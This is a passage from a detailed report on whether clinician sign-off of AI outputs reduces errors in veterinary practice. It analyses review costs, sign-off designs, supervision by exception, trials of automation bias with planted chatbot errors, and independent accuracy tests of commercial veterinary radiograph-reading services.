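Review itself has a cost. A rule from *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies equally well to a clinic. Let *r* be the error rate after review, *L* the loss from one error and *k* the cost of reviewing one output. Accepting an output unreviewed costs *eL* on average, while reviewing it costs *k* + *rL*, so review is worthwhile only if

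*e* − *r* > *k* ÷ *L*.

In the case that leaves 65 errors, review lowers the error rate by 3.5 percentage points. If an average error does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of the vet's time, review is worthwhile only if it takes less than three and a half minutes. When an error could kill a dog, a much longer review is justified. But if review raises the error rate, higher stakes make that form of review even harder to justify.

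### Forms of sign-off

Clinics and vendors can arrange sign-off in several ways, each of which acts on a different part of the model.

| Design | How it works | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading first | The vet records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer | Raises *c* by limiting automation bias |
| AI as second reader | The vet and the AI read the case separately, and the software compares the results | Raises *c* by exposing disagreements |
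| Specialist review of disagreements | A specialist decides when the vet and the AI differ | Raises *c* and lowers *o* |
| Forced pause | The vet must wait, or consider an alternative, before accepting | Raises *c* |
| Blocked auto-accept | The software files nothing until the vet acts | Stops *c* from being zero because nobody looked |
| "Ready for review" mark | The report stays marked as a draft until the vet clears or edits it | Same as blocked auto-accept |
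| Hiding low-confidence outputs | The tool gives no answer when it is unsure | Lowers *e* among the outputs shown |

Having the vet read the case before seeing the AI's answer works best if the AI cannot see the vet's answer either. In a trial with doctors, reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) told a chatbot to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's assessment. They found signs that its analysis was still anchored on the doctor's answer. A vet who types "I think this is pancreatitis" before asking for a second opinion may get the same diagnosis back because the AI was influenced by it.

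In breast screening, two people traditionally read each mammogram. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes one arrangement in which AI acts as the second reader, and a second person reads the case only when the AI disagrees with the first. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that using AI as a second reader would cut total reading time by 32.1% but require 60.3% more arbitration reads, in which someone settles a disputed case.

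The audit from *Complementary Vulnerabilities* shows how specialist review could reduce errors. If every case is treated as a yes-or-no question, always following the clinician would leave 95 errors and always following the model would leave 75. The two disagree in 140 cases. If a specialist settled 80% of these correctly (again an illustrative figure), 28 errors would remain among them, plus the 15 cases where the clinician and the model were both wrong, for a total of 43. A general practice would have to send those 140 cases to an outside radiologist, and the owners would probably have to pay.

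Researchers call forced pauses "cognitive forcing functions". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. The versions that reduce overreliance most also tend to frustrate users. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a psychiatric study in which three forcing functions failed. Asking a vet to think of reasons the AI might be wrong could also raise *o*, because a determined reviewer can find a reason to doubt almost any radiograph.

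Features that block auto-accept or mark reports for review are easier to build. Digitail says its assistant drafts a note from dictation, which the vet reviews, adjusts and adds to the record. MetronMind makes software for reading veterinary radiographs. Its chief executive told Nolen, in *Building a framework for responsible AI in veterinary medicine*, that each report carries a "Ready for review" watermark and that the vet has to clear or edit the report before it is final. These features ensure that someone acts, but a vet can clear a watermark without opening the images. Gitau recommends interfaces that make disagreement easy, which matters if approval takes one click and a correction takes several minutes.

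If the tool hides its low-confidence outputs, the vet has to read those cases, which are probably hard ones, without assistance. Hiding them can also remove the benefit of reviewing the rest. Suppose the tool withholds 100 of its 1,000 readings, including 50 of the 100 wrong ones. Its error rate on the remaining 900 is then about 5.6%. If *c* is still 80% and *o* 5%, the vet corrects 40 wrong readings but changes about 43 correct ones to wrong, so review no longer helps. Withholding an output may also affect the vet's judgement. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, found that clinicians undertreated patients more often when told that the AI was deferring to them than when they had no AI.

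### Approving each output or supervising by exception

In all of these designs, a person can approve every output. The alternative is supervision by exception, in which people review only the outputs that the system flags and, usually, a random sample of the rest. This is close to what the BVA calls a human on the loop.

Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that supervision by exception can be safer as well as cheaper. They cite research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. As a tool improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewing its output becomes more like this kind of watching. Their coaching chatbot for therapy patients had held more than 350,000 conversations. A second AI model monitors them for signs of danger, and clinicians review flagged cases, low-scoring conversations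 and a random sample of unflagged ones. Several of the authors work for Grow Therapy, which runs the chatbot and could not run it this way if a clinician had to approve every message.

The model gives their argument some support. If a flag catches 85 of the 100 wrong readings in the earlier example of 1,000 radiographs, and also picks out 90 of the 900 right ones, the vet reviews 175 cases instead of 1,000. With *c* at 80% and *o* at 5%, about 37 errors remain, compared with 65 when the vet reviews everything. The improvement comes from not reviewing 810 of the right readings. If the flag caught only half of the wrong readings, the two methods would leave about the same number of errors.

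So the choice depends heavily on how reliable the flag is. The 85% matches a trial in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, where a chatbot meant to call a nurse when uncertain failed to do so for six of 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary, warns that most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits and so may not hand over when they should. An image reader trained on almost no lung metastases could label the film of Dr Smith's Labrador normal with high confidence, so no one would check it.

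A general practice takes few enough radiographs for a vet to look at each one, and a single missed error can be fatal, so the case for approving each reading is strong if *c* is high enough. Supervision by exception makes more sense for high-volume, low-risk tasks such as appointment messages. The EDPS (2026) similarly accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses. Professional rules may limit vets' choice, however. According to Digitail, a professional standard that the Alberta Veterinary Medical Association published in January 2026 requires vets to confirm AI recommendations before diagnosing or treating, and to review AI-generated records before filing them.

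### Measuring *c* and *o*

The model treats *c* and *o* as fixed, but reviewers change as they use a tool. They may come to trust it too much, tire of its alerts or learn when to doubt it. A vet's *c* in the first week may therefore be a poor estimate of the same vet's *c* a year later. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes.

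The model also assumes that each output is either right or wrong. A scribe's note contains dozens of statements, and a vet might correct the drug dose but miss a record of an examination that never happened. A vet can also replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

A clinic cannot work out *c* and *o* from how often its vets disagree with the tool. In the case that leaves 105 errors, the vet changes 85 readings, correcting 40 that were wrong and overturning 45 that were right. A vet who corrected 85 of the tool's 100 errors and overturned no correct readings would also change 85 readings, but would leave only 15 errors. To tell these vets apart, someone has to compare the readings with a reference standard.

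One method is to plant known errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, proposes measuring over time how many planted faults reviewers catch. A clinic could do the same with old radiographs whose outcomes it knows, attaching false reports to some and correct reports to others, as long as it kept these reports out of live patient records. It could then estimate *c* from the false reports and *o* from the correct ones. Vets who knew they were being tested might look more carefully than usual.

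Amoei and colleagues recommend first recording the clinician's unaided judgement and the AI's answer on the same cases, then repeating the audit with clinicians using the tool. The sample has to be large, because if about 1% of cases involve serious harm, an audit would need around 1,000 cases to include about ten of them. Few veterinary practices could check that many readings against CT or tissue samples, so vendors, large practice groups or universities would have to do most of these audits. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a test of commercial software, treats it as an open question whether vets over-rely on AI suggestions or override them when they should.

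## Controlled experiments on clinicians reviewing AI output

Researchers running a controlled experiment know which AI outputs are wrong, which a clinic rarely does, so they can measure how often reviewers catch the errors. Nearly all such experiments come from human medicine, and most use vignettes, written case descriptions that a doctor works through on a screen. Some researchers insert errors into the AI's advice to see how much wrong outputs worsen clinicians' answers. Others leave the advice unchanged and compare everyone's answers with a reference standard, which also shows how much correct outputs help.

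### Wrong advice from a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could see the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six vignettes. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

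Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval (CI), the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

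These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because both groups saw the same advice on three of the six vignettes. If the whole gap arose in the three altered cases, physicians shown the errors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here than in an accuracy test because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without the chatbot. It also cannot show whether the AI literacy training helped, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done worse. It therefore does not support the reading in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter article, that the training made no difference. The result does show that 20 hours of training does not make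 physicians immune to the chatbot's errors.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the drop is the ordinary effect of bad information, and that uniform suspicion of AI is the wrong remedy. A doctor who receives another patient's blood results is also likely to reach the wrong diagnosis, without any special faith in laboratories. To separate automation bias from this effect, researchers would have to give some physicians the same wrong advice labelled as, for example, a colleague's opinion. If physicians followed that advice just as often, the machine source would explain little. Qazi and colleagues did not make that comparison. However, their physicians had the facts of each case and reference sources to check them against, so the result does fit the usual definition of automation bias.

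The patient is no better off under either explanation, but the explanation does affect what a clinic should do, and the reply makes a good point here. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term "cognitive deference" for giving an AI recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. In its view, whether this is reasonable depends on how good the advice is and why the clinician accepts it. A vet who becomes more suspicious of every AI reading will catch more wrong readings but also overturn more right ones.

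### Inexperienced and experienced reviewers

Ashoo also describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, which tested whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, in medical information written by GPT-4o. Across simulated encounters, the clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and about 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which is a problem for sign-off because a vet would want to rely on extra care in the cases that could end in euthanasia.

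Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects 15.8% of its wrong outputs. Review would then reduce errors only if the reviewer overturned fewer than about 1.8% of the right outputs. We can't tell from the detection rate alone whether these clinicians would have stayed below that limit, because someone who flagged every sentence would have a detection rate of 100% without separating right sentences from wrong ones.

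Ashoo suggests a reason why checking is so hard. A clinician can easily confirm that a cited source exists, but the recommendation may be wrong even if every citation is genuine. Checking that the output reflects the source accurately takes longer, and working out whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient can mean redoing the reasoning from the start.

Novices seem especially vulnerable to misleading AI output. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 early-stage medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

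In August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues published a larger study in *Nature Medicine* that covered a wider range of experience. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. On those figures, the explanations would help laypeople on average only if the tool was right more than about 62% of the time.

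The primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students were more likely than the physicians to defer to wrong advice. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

Experience may explain why these physicians resisted wrong advice when those in the Pakistani trial did not, since Qazi and colleagues required only a medical degree, registration and the AI course. Or the difference may lie in the task, because a doctor looking at a picture of a rash can compare it directly with the software's output. If so, that is encouraging for vets who check radiograph reports. It is also encouraging that the primary care physicians resisted wrong advice without being skin specialists, since a general-practice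 vet is in a similar position with a chest film. A new graduate working alone, though, may be closer to the medical student.

### The order of work

Columbia DBMI reports that experienced physicians became noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation. This supports having the vet read the radiograph first.

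Everett and colleagues tested the order of work directly and got a less clear-cut result. They recruited 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training and almost all working in internal medicine. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both. One group could consult it from the outset. The other answered first using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. Everyone had an hour for up to six vignettes, and graders who did not know the source of the answers marked them on a 19-point scale.

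Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But the physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better (95% CI 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would affect a patient most.

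This need not contradict the dermatology study. The researchers planted no errors here, and the AI alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for unaided physicians, so deferring to it usually raised the score. Seeing the AI's answer first makes people follow it more, and whether that helps depends on how often the answer is right. A vet who wants sign-off to catch the tool's mistakes should still assess the case before seeing the AI's answer.

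When the physician read the case first in this trial, the AI tended to anchor on the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent output contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Software that receives only the radiograph does not have this problem.

The AI also made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 fell by one point out of four. Everett and colleagues say that judging the tool's safety would require knowing how often such drops happen, how serious they are and how likely they are to harm a patient. The scores alone can't establish all of this.

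### Accuracy cues

One way to help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones is to show them how reliable each output is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. The design resembled that of Qazi and colleagues, with six vignettes and deliberate, clinically significant errors in the advice on three of them. But this trial used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and gave the flawed advice to both groups.

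One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for the specific case, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

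This is the most promising result so far for improving review, and it fits the argument against uniform suspicion, since a traffic light tells the physician which answers to doubt. But the estimate is imprecise, with an interval that runs from a barely worthwhile improvement to a large one. The physicians also got the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

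The bigger doubt is whether the traffic light would work on a tool's own errors. There is no particular reason for other language models to make the same error that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's advice, but real errors often come from gaps that many models share. If all three models had been trained on little material about French bulldogs, they might give the same wrong answer and the vet would see a green light, which would make matters worse.

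### Pathologists with a tool that was rarely wrong

The experiments with planted errors suggest that review is weak. A trial in lung pathology gives a more favourable picture of working with AI, but not of reviewers' ability to catch its mistakes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed an AI tool called PulmoFoundation and tested it with eight board-certified pathologists, as reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Each pathologist diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with the tool and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings.

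The pathologists were right in 91.7% of readings with the tool and 83.2% without it. All eight improved. Accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among the four junior pathologists and by 4.4 among the four senior ones. The median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76.

The tool's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%.

| What happened when the tool was wrong | Readings |
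|---|---|
| Pathologist reached the correct diagnosis | 26 |
| Pathologist matched the tool's error, having been right on the case without the tool | 12 |
| Pathologist matched the tool's error, having also been wrong without the tool | 81 |
| Pathologist gave a different wrong diagnosis | 1 |
| Total | 120 |

Only the 12 readings in the second row met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. In total, pathologists did worse with the tool, for any reason, in only 32 readings. By comparison, there were 477 readings in which a pathologist who was wrong without the tool was right with it.

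These figures are compatible with the trials that planted errors. The pathologists corrected just 22% of the tool's wrong predictions, not much better than the junior clinicians' 15.8% for hallucinations, but their tool was wrong much less often. If a wrong answer lowers scores by 28 points, as the Pakistani trial suggests, the average falls by 14 points when half the answers are wrong and by 0.6 of a point when 2.3% are. The benefit from the right answers easily outweighs that smaller loss.

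Every pathologist read every case, so the 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each read eight times. A few easier or harder slides could therefore have changed the 22% a lot.

Those cases were also hard for people. Pathologists working without the tool were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 matching readings, or 68%, compared with 17% across the whole trial. This is strong evidence that human and AI errors overlap. Few of the matched errors count as harm because the pathologist would usually have been wrong without the tool. In those readings the tool made nothing worse, but having both a pathologist and the tool assess the case did not help either.

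### When the tool is better than its reviewer

The strongest objection to human sign-off is that a reviewer who is less accurate than the tool may do more harm than good. The lung pathology trial offers some support for this. Pathologists using the tool gave a wrong diagnosis in 8.3% of the 5,264 readings, or about 437 errors, while the tool's own predictions were wrong in 2.3%. Accepting every prediction without review would have left 120 errors.

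By subtraction, there were roughly 340 readings in which the tool was right and the pathologist ended up wrong. In about 320 of these, the pathologist was also wrong on the same case without the tool, so seeing the correct answer had not changed the diagnosis. These pathologists lost far more correct diagnoses by giving AI output too little weight than through automation bias. More suspicion would probably have made things worse. Overturning just 1% more of the correct predictions would have added about 51 errors, and to offset them the pathologists would have had to catch more than half of the 93 wrong predictions they had accepted.

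Veterinary experiments comparing vets with and without AI are hard to find, but one from 2020 points the same way. Boissady and colleagues built a neural network to find 15 types of chest lesion in dogs and cats. They compared the network, vets working alone and vets using the network on 120 radiographs, marking each against a veterinary radiologist's report. The error rate was 10.7% for the network, 16.8% for the vets alone and 17.2% for the vets using the network. The vets apparently gained nothing from a tool more accurate than they were. The comparison somewhat favoured the network, because the researchers trained it on radiologists' reports and then marked it against the same kind of report.

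Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October. In this system, several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

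| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues (diagnosis score) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Guo and colleagues (correct readings) | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| Boissady and colleagues (100% minus error rate) | 83.2% | 82.8% | 89.3% |
| Microsoft AI, very hard cases (correct diagnoses) | 36% | Not tested | 83% |

Wherever researchers measured both, the AI alone scored higher than clinicians with AI, although the difference in the trial by Everett and colleagues was small enough to be chance. Microsoft's study reports no figure for doctors reviewing the system's answers, so it does not test sign-off, but it does show how demanding the reviewer's job would be. In 100 of the very hard cases, the system would get 83 right and 17 wrong. A doctor who overturned a tenth of the right answers would introduce about eight errors, and would have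 to correct about half of the 17 wrong answers just to offset them. Those corrections would be difficult because the system, which got these cases wrong, was more accurate overall than the doctors in the study.

The physicians in that comparison were at a disadvantage. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's 2025 paper on an earlier version, reports that physicians with a median of 12 years' experience scored only 20% on the benchmark, which turns 304 of the journal's teaching cases into step-by-step encounters. Specialists or teams normally handle such cases, as Dmytro Syzov notes in a 2026 article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, but neither took part in the October study, where the physicians worked alone. This limits the comparison much less for a vet in a small practice, who often works alone and has no specialist to call.

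On average accuracy, the objection is sound for some tools and some tasks. But the evidence does not justify removing clinician sign-off, partly because a tool's superiority can disappear when the task changes. Guo and colleagues also used their tool on consecutive patients at one hospital to predict, from slides of the original tumour, whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients whose nodes were clear. A pathologist who had learned from the other tasks to trust the tool without question would have been badly misled on this one.

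"AI alone" also means something different in an experiment than in a clinic, because people have already taken the history, examined the patient, chosen the tests and typed up the findings, or selected and scanned the right slides. Everett and colleagues list this among the limits of their trial, and add that language models may have an unfair advantage on vignettes because their training material contains so many. In a clinic, the person who signs off the report may be the only one able to notice that the films belong to another dog, or that the report describes a lung lesion on the wrong side.

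Clinicians can also stay involved when the tool is more accurate. Guo and colleagues propose that when the tool is highly confident a sample is malignant, the first pathologist should sign out the case without a second pathologist's confirmation. In their group of consecutive patients, 68.8% of biopsies would have avoided a second review, and none of those predictions of cancer was wrong. For frozen sections, which pathologists examine while the patient is still in surgery, the share was 83.0%, and 99.1% of the predictions were right. The researchers fixed the required accuracy in advance but chose the confidence cut-offs on these same patients, so the tool was bound to meet the requirement, and it has yet to meet it on new patients. The confident group also included only about 172 biopsies, so finding no errors is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

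Few general practices have a second reader to spare. For them, the objection means that a vet who disagrees with a tool that has proved more accurate on that exact task should get another opinion rather than simply overrule it. Where nobody has shown that the tool is more accurate, the objection doesn't apply, and the vet has no reason to defer to the tool.

### From vignettes to a working clinic

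Most of these experiments gave reviewers easier conditions than a busy vet has. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent an average of 10 to 11 minutes on each case, received $100 or $199 for the hour and were told beforehand that the AI's output could contain errors. No owner was waiting and no other patient needed attention. Clinicians who miss an error under these conditions will probably miss it in a clinic too, and at the end of a long day they may also miss errors they would have caught in the experiment.

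The error rates in these trials are also artificial. When half the advice is wrong, a physician may notice within an hour that the chatbot is unreliable and start checking more carefully. With a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases, a vet may go weeks without seeing an obvious mistake. None of these trials followed clinicians long enough to show how months of mostly correct output affect their checking.

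Planted errors can also fall on easier cases than real AI errors do. A researcher can attach a false diagnosis to a case that most physicians would have solved unaided, where it does a lot of damage. The tool's own errors tend to fall on hard cases, as they did in the lung pathology trial, where the pathologist would often have been wrong anyway. Experiments with planted errors may therefore exaggerate the harm that AI adds to ordinary practice. They may also exaggerate how often reviewers would catch a real error, because false answers are easier to reject when the question is easy.

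A vignette ends when the doctor answers. In practice, a doctor can ask another question, repeat a test or wait a week to see whether the treatment works, and doctors discover many wrong diagnoses that way. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned. The gap between a score and an outcome is harder to predict for animals. A vet can feel the abdomen again or ask the owner what the dog ate, but has no chance to revise the first diagnosis if the owner cannot pay for the next test or chooses euthanasia that afternoon.

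## Accuracy tests of products on sale and audits of what vendors disclose

A clinic needs to know how often a tool is wrong before it can decide how to use it. If a vet corrects 80% of wrong readings and overturns 5% of right ones, as in the earlier example, review reduces errors only if the tool misreads more than about 6% of radiographs. Without knowing the tool's error rate, a clinic can't tell whether review helps, give an owner a figure for the risk, or notice later that the tool has got worse.

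Few clinics could measure a tool's detection rate themselves. If a tool detects about 75% of lung nodules, a clinic would need about 72 dogs with confirmed nodules to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. If 5% of the dogs it X-rays have nodules, it would have to confirm the diagnoses of more than 1,400 dogs to find that many. Because many animals get little follow-up, clinics depend on tests by outside researchers and on what the vendor publishes.

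### Six radiology services tested on the same dogs

The broadest independent comparison comes from Murdoch University in Australia. Ma, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot study*, collected abdominal radiographs of 53 dogs from general practices and sent them to six commercial AI services between September and December 2024. The team had confirmed each dog's diagnosis by surgery, post-mortem examination, CT, ultrasound, cytology or response to treatment. The services rejected a few submissions, leaving 307 of a possible 318 readings.

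The six services' sensitivity for individual findings ranged from 28% to 78%, and only 25% to 54% of the findings they reported were correct. Most worryingly, the best service detected only 69% of cases of small intestine obstruction, an emergency that often needs surgery, and the worst detected 23%. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the services appeared suitable for clinical use in its current form.

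They also scored the services on a simpler question, whether the dog had any disease. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 90%, but 51 of the 53 dogs were ill, so a service that called every dog abnormal would have been right 96% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this imbalance and ranged from 60% to 65%. However, specificity was based on only two healthy dogs, so a different answer on one of them would move a service's balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. The study is therefore much better evidence about missed disease than about false alarms in healthy animals.

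The team also checked whether poor radiographs caused the errors. According to their summary in *Abstracts of the European Veterinary Diagnostic Imaging (EVDI) Congress* (2026), 37 of the 53 studies had technical faults such as a rotated patient or the wrong exposure. The services' error rate was 19% on these and 17% on the rest. With only 16 studies free of faults, this small difference could easily be chance. If it is real, better positioning would prevent only a small share of the errors.

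Steve Joslyn, one of the researchers, may have a commercial interest in the subject. The Vet Vault's *AI Radiology for Vets* (2025), a podcast episode about the study, introduces him as a veterinary radiologist and "Vedi entrepreneur". This is a reason for another group to repeat the study, though the use of confirmed diagnoses reduces how much a researcher's opinion could affect the scores.

A clinic's concern about a service that misses three in ten obstructions should also depend on how many its own vets would miss. Even a mediocre service may catch something for a vet who reads the X-rays carefully and treats the AI report as an extra opinion. A vet who sends a vomiting dog home because the report shows no obstruction is much more likely to miss one.

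### SignalRAY and eleven radiologists

A study of SignalRAY, software that reads around 50,000 radiographs a week for more than 2,300 clinics, reached a far more favourable conclusion. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025) tested the July 2022 version on 50 sets of radiographs, from 40 dogs and 10 cats. Eleven board-certified radiologists each reported on about half of the same sets. The researchers divided the reports into 16,434 judgements that a finding was normal or abnormal.

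They had no surgery or CT results to judge these against, so they counted a finding as abnormal if at least half of the observers called it abnormal, with the software counted as one of the observers.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignalRAY | 90.2% | 68.8% | 94.4% |
| Best radiologist | 91.0% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Median radiologist | 87.5% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Worst radiologist | 82.2% | 64.3% | 79.8% |

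The best, median and worst radiologists differ from column to column. The software was nearly as accurate as the best radiologist, and Ndiaye and colleagues concluded that it performs almost as well as the best veterinary radiologist.

Accuracy favours the software here because 84% of the findings were normal and SignalRAY rarely raised a false alarm, though it missed nearly a third of the abnormalities. A reader who called everything normal would have scored 84%, slightly more than the least accurate radiologist. If more than about 28% of the findings had been abnormal, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the radiologist with the median accuracy would have been more accurate than the software.

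Ndiaye and colleagues also wrote that the software was better at confirming that findings were normal than at detecting abnormal ones. As with the lung nodule reader, this does not make its "normal" results especially trustworthy. With 16% of findings abnormal, about 6% of those that SignalRAY labels normal are abnormal, compared with about 3% for the radiologist with the median accuracy.

Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the six-service test, criticised *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* in a commentary. Their main objection is that the software helped decide the correct answers it was scored against. This is a fair criticism, but every radiologist also had a vote, so the circularity probably raised all the scores and does not by itself explain the ranking. The larger problem is that the study measured agreement with colleagues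 rather than accuracy. If most observers overlooked a tumour, "normal" would count as the correct reading.

The commentary also questions how Ndiaye and colleagues handled trivial findings. They counted clinically insignificant abnormalities as abnormal and treated anything a radiologist didn't mention as normal. Radiologists often leave harmless abnormalities out of a report, which would count as a miss under this scoring. If that happened here, the radiologists' true sensitivity is higher than the table suggests, and the software is further behind them at detecting disease.

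The 16,434 judgements also came from only 50 patients, and several radiologists judged the same findings, but the statistical test treated every judgement as independent. This exaggerates the certainty of the comparisons. With so few patients, the lack of a significant difference between SignalRAY and the best radiologist is weak evidence that they are equally good. Joslyn and colleagues add that the images probably came from a teaching hospital, where radiographic technique is likely to be better than in general practice.

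Ndiaye and colleagues had already acknowledged that the sample was small and that a consensus can be wrong, and they expected newer versions of the software to do better. They do not appear to have published a reply to the commentary.

The two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions, though their results were not far apart. SignalRAY's sensitivity of 68.8% falls within the 28% to 78% range of the six services. The conclusions differ largely because one study consisted mostly of normal findings, which raised the score of a tool that left them unflagged, while the other consisted almost entirely of sick dogs. Neither study supports a vet relying on a clear report alone to rule out disease.

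### Vetology's lung nodule figures from 2023 to 2026

Pomerantz and colleagues tested Vetology's lung nodule reader and found a sensitivity of 55.4% and a specificity of 93.75%. The result, published in 2023, is now mostly of historical interest, but it gives a baseline for the company's later versions.

Suppose that only 5% of 1,000 dogs have nodules, half the share in the earlier example. The software flags about 28 of the 50 dogs with nodules and misses 22. It also wrongly flags about 59 of the 950 dogs without nodules and clears 891. Only 28 of the 87 positive reports, roughly one in three, are correct. If vets cancelled surgery after every positive report, they would cancel it for 59 dogs without nodules. A clear report lowers a dog's chance of having nodules from 5% to about 2.4%.

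The "one in three" figure is itself uncertain because the specificity estimate comes from 32 dogs and has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 99%. Only about 12% of positive reports would be right at the bottom of that range and nearly 80% at the top, so a clinic couldn't responsibly quote an owner any single figure from this test.

No outside group appears to have repeated the nodule test on a later version, but Vetology now publishes its own results. As of 6 November 2026, Vetology's *Full Metrics by Condition* covers 92 classifiers, each trained to detect one condition. Two are for lung nodules in dogs, one towards the front and underside of the chest and the other towards the back and top. Vetology had published figures for earlier versions of both, released in February. The table applies each set of figures to 1,000 dogs, 50 of which have the relevant kind of nodule.

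| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Nodules missed | False positives | Positive reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by Pomerantz and colleagues | 55.4% | 93.75% | 22 | 59 | 32% |
| Front and underside, February 2026 | 80.1% | 88.4% | 10 | 110 | 27% |
| Front and underside, August 2026 | 73.4% | 96.4% | 13 | 34 | 52% |
| Back and top, February 2026 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 13 | 85 | 31% |
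| Back and top, July 2026 | 73.1% | 98.3% | 13 | 16 | 70% |

By these figures, the summer versions raise far fewer false alarms than the February ones, but the classifier for the front of the chest seems to miss more nodules. Part of the change may come from using a different set of test cases each time. Still, a clinic that set its review rules in March would have been using noticeably different software by September.

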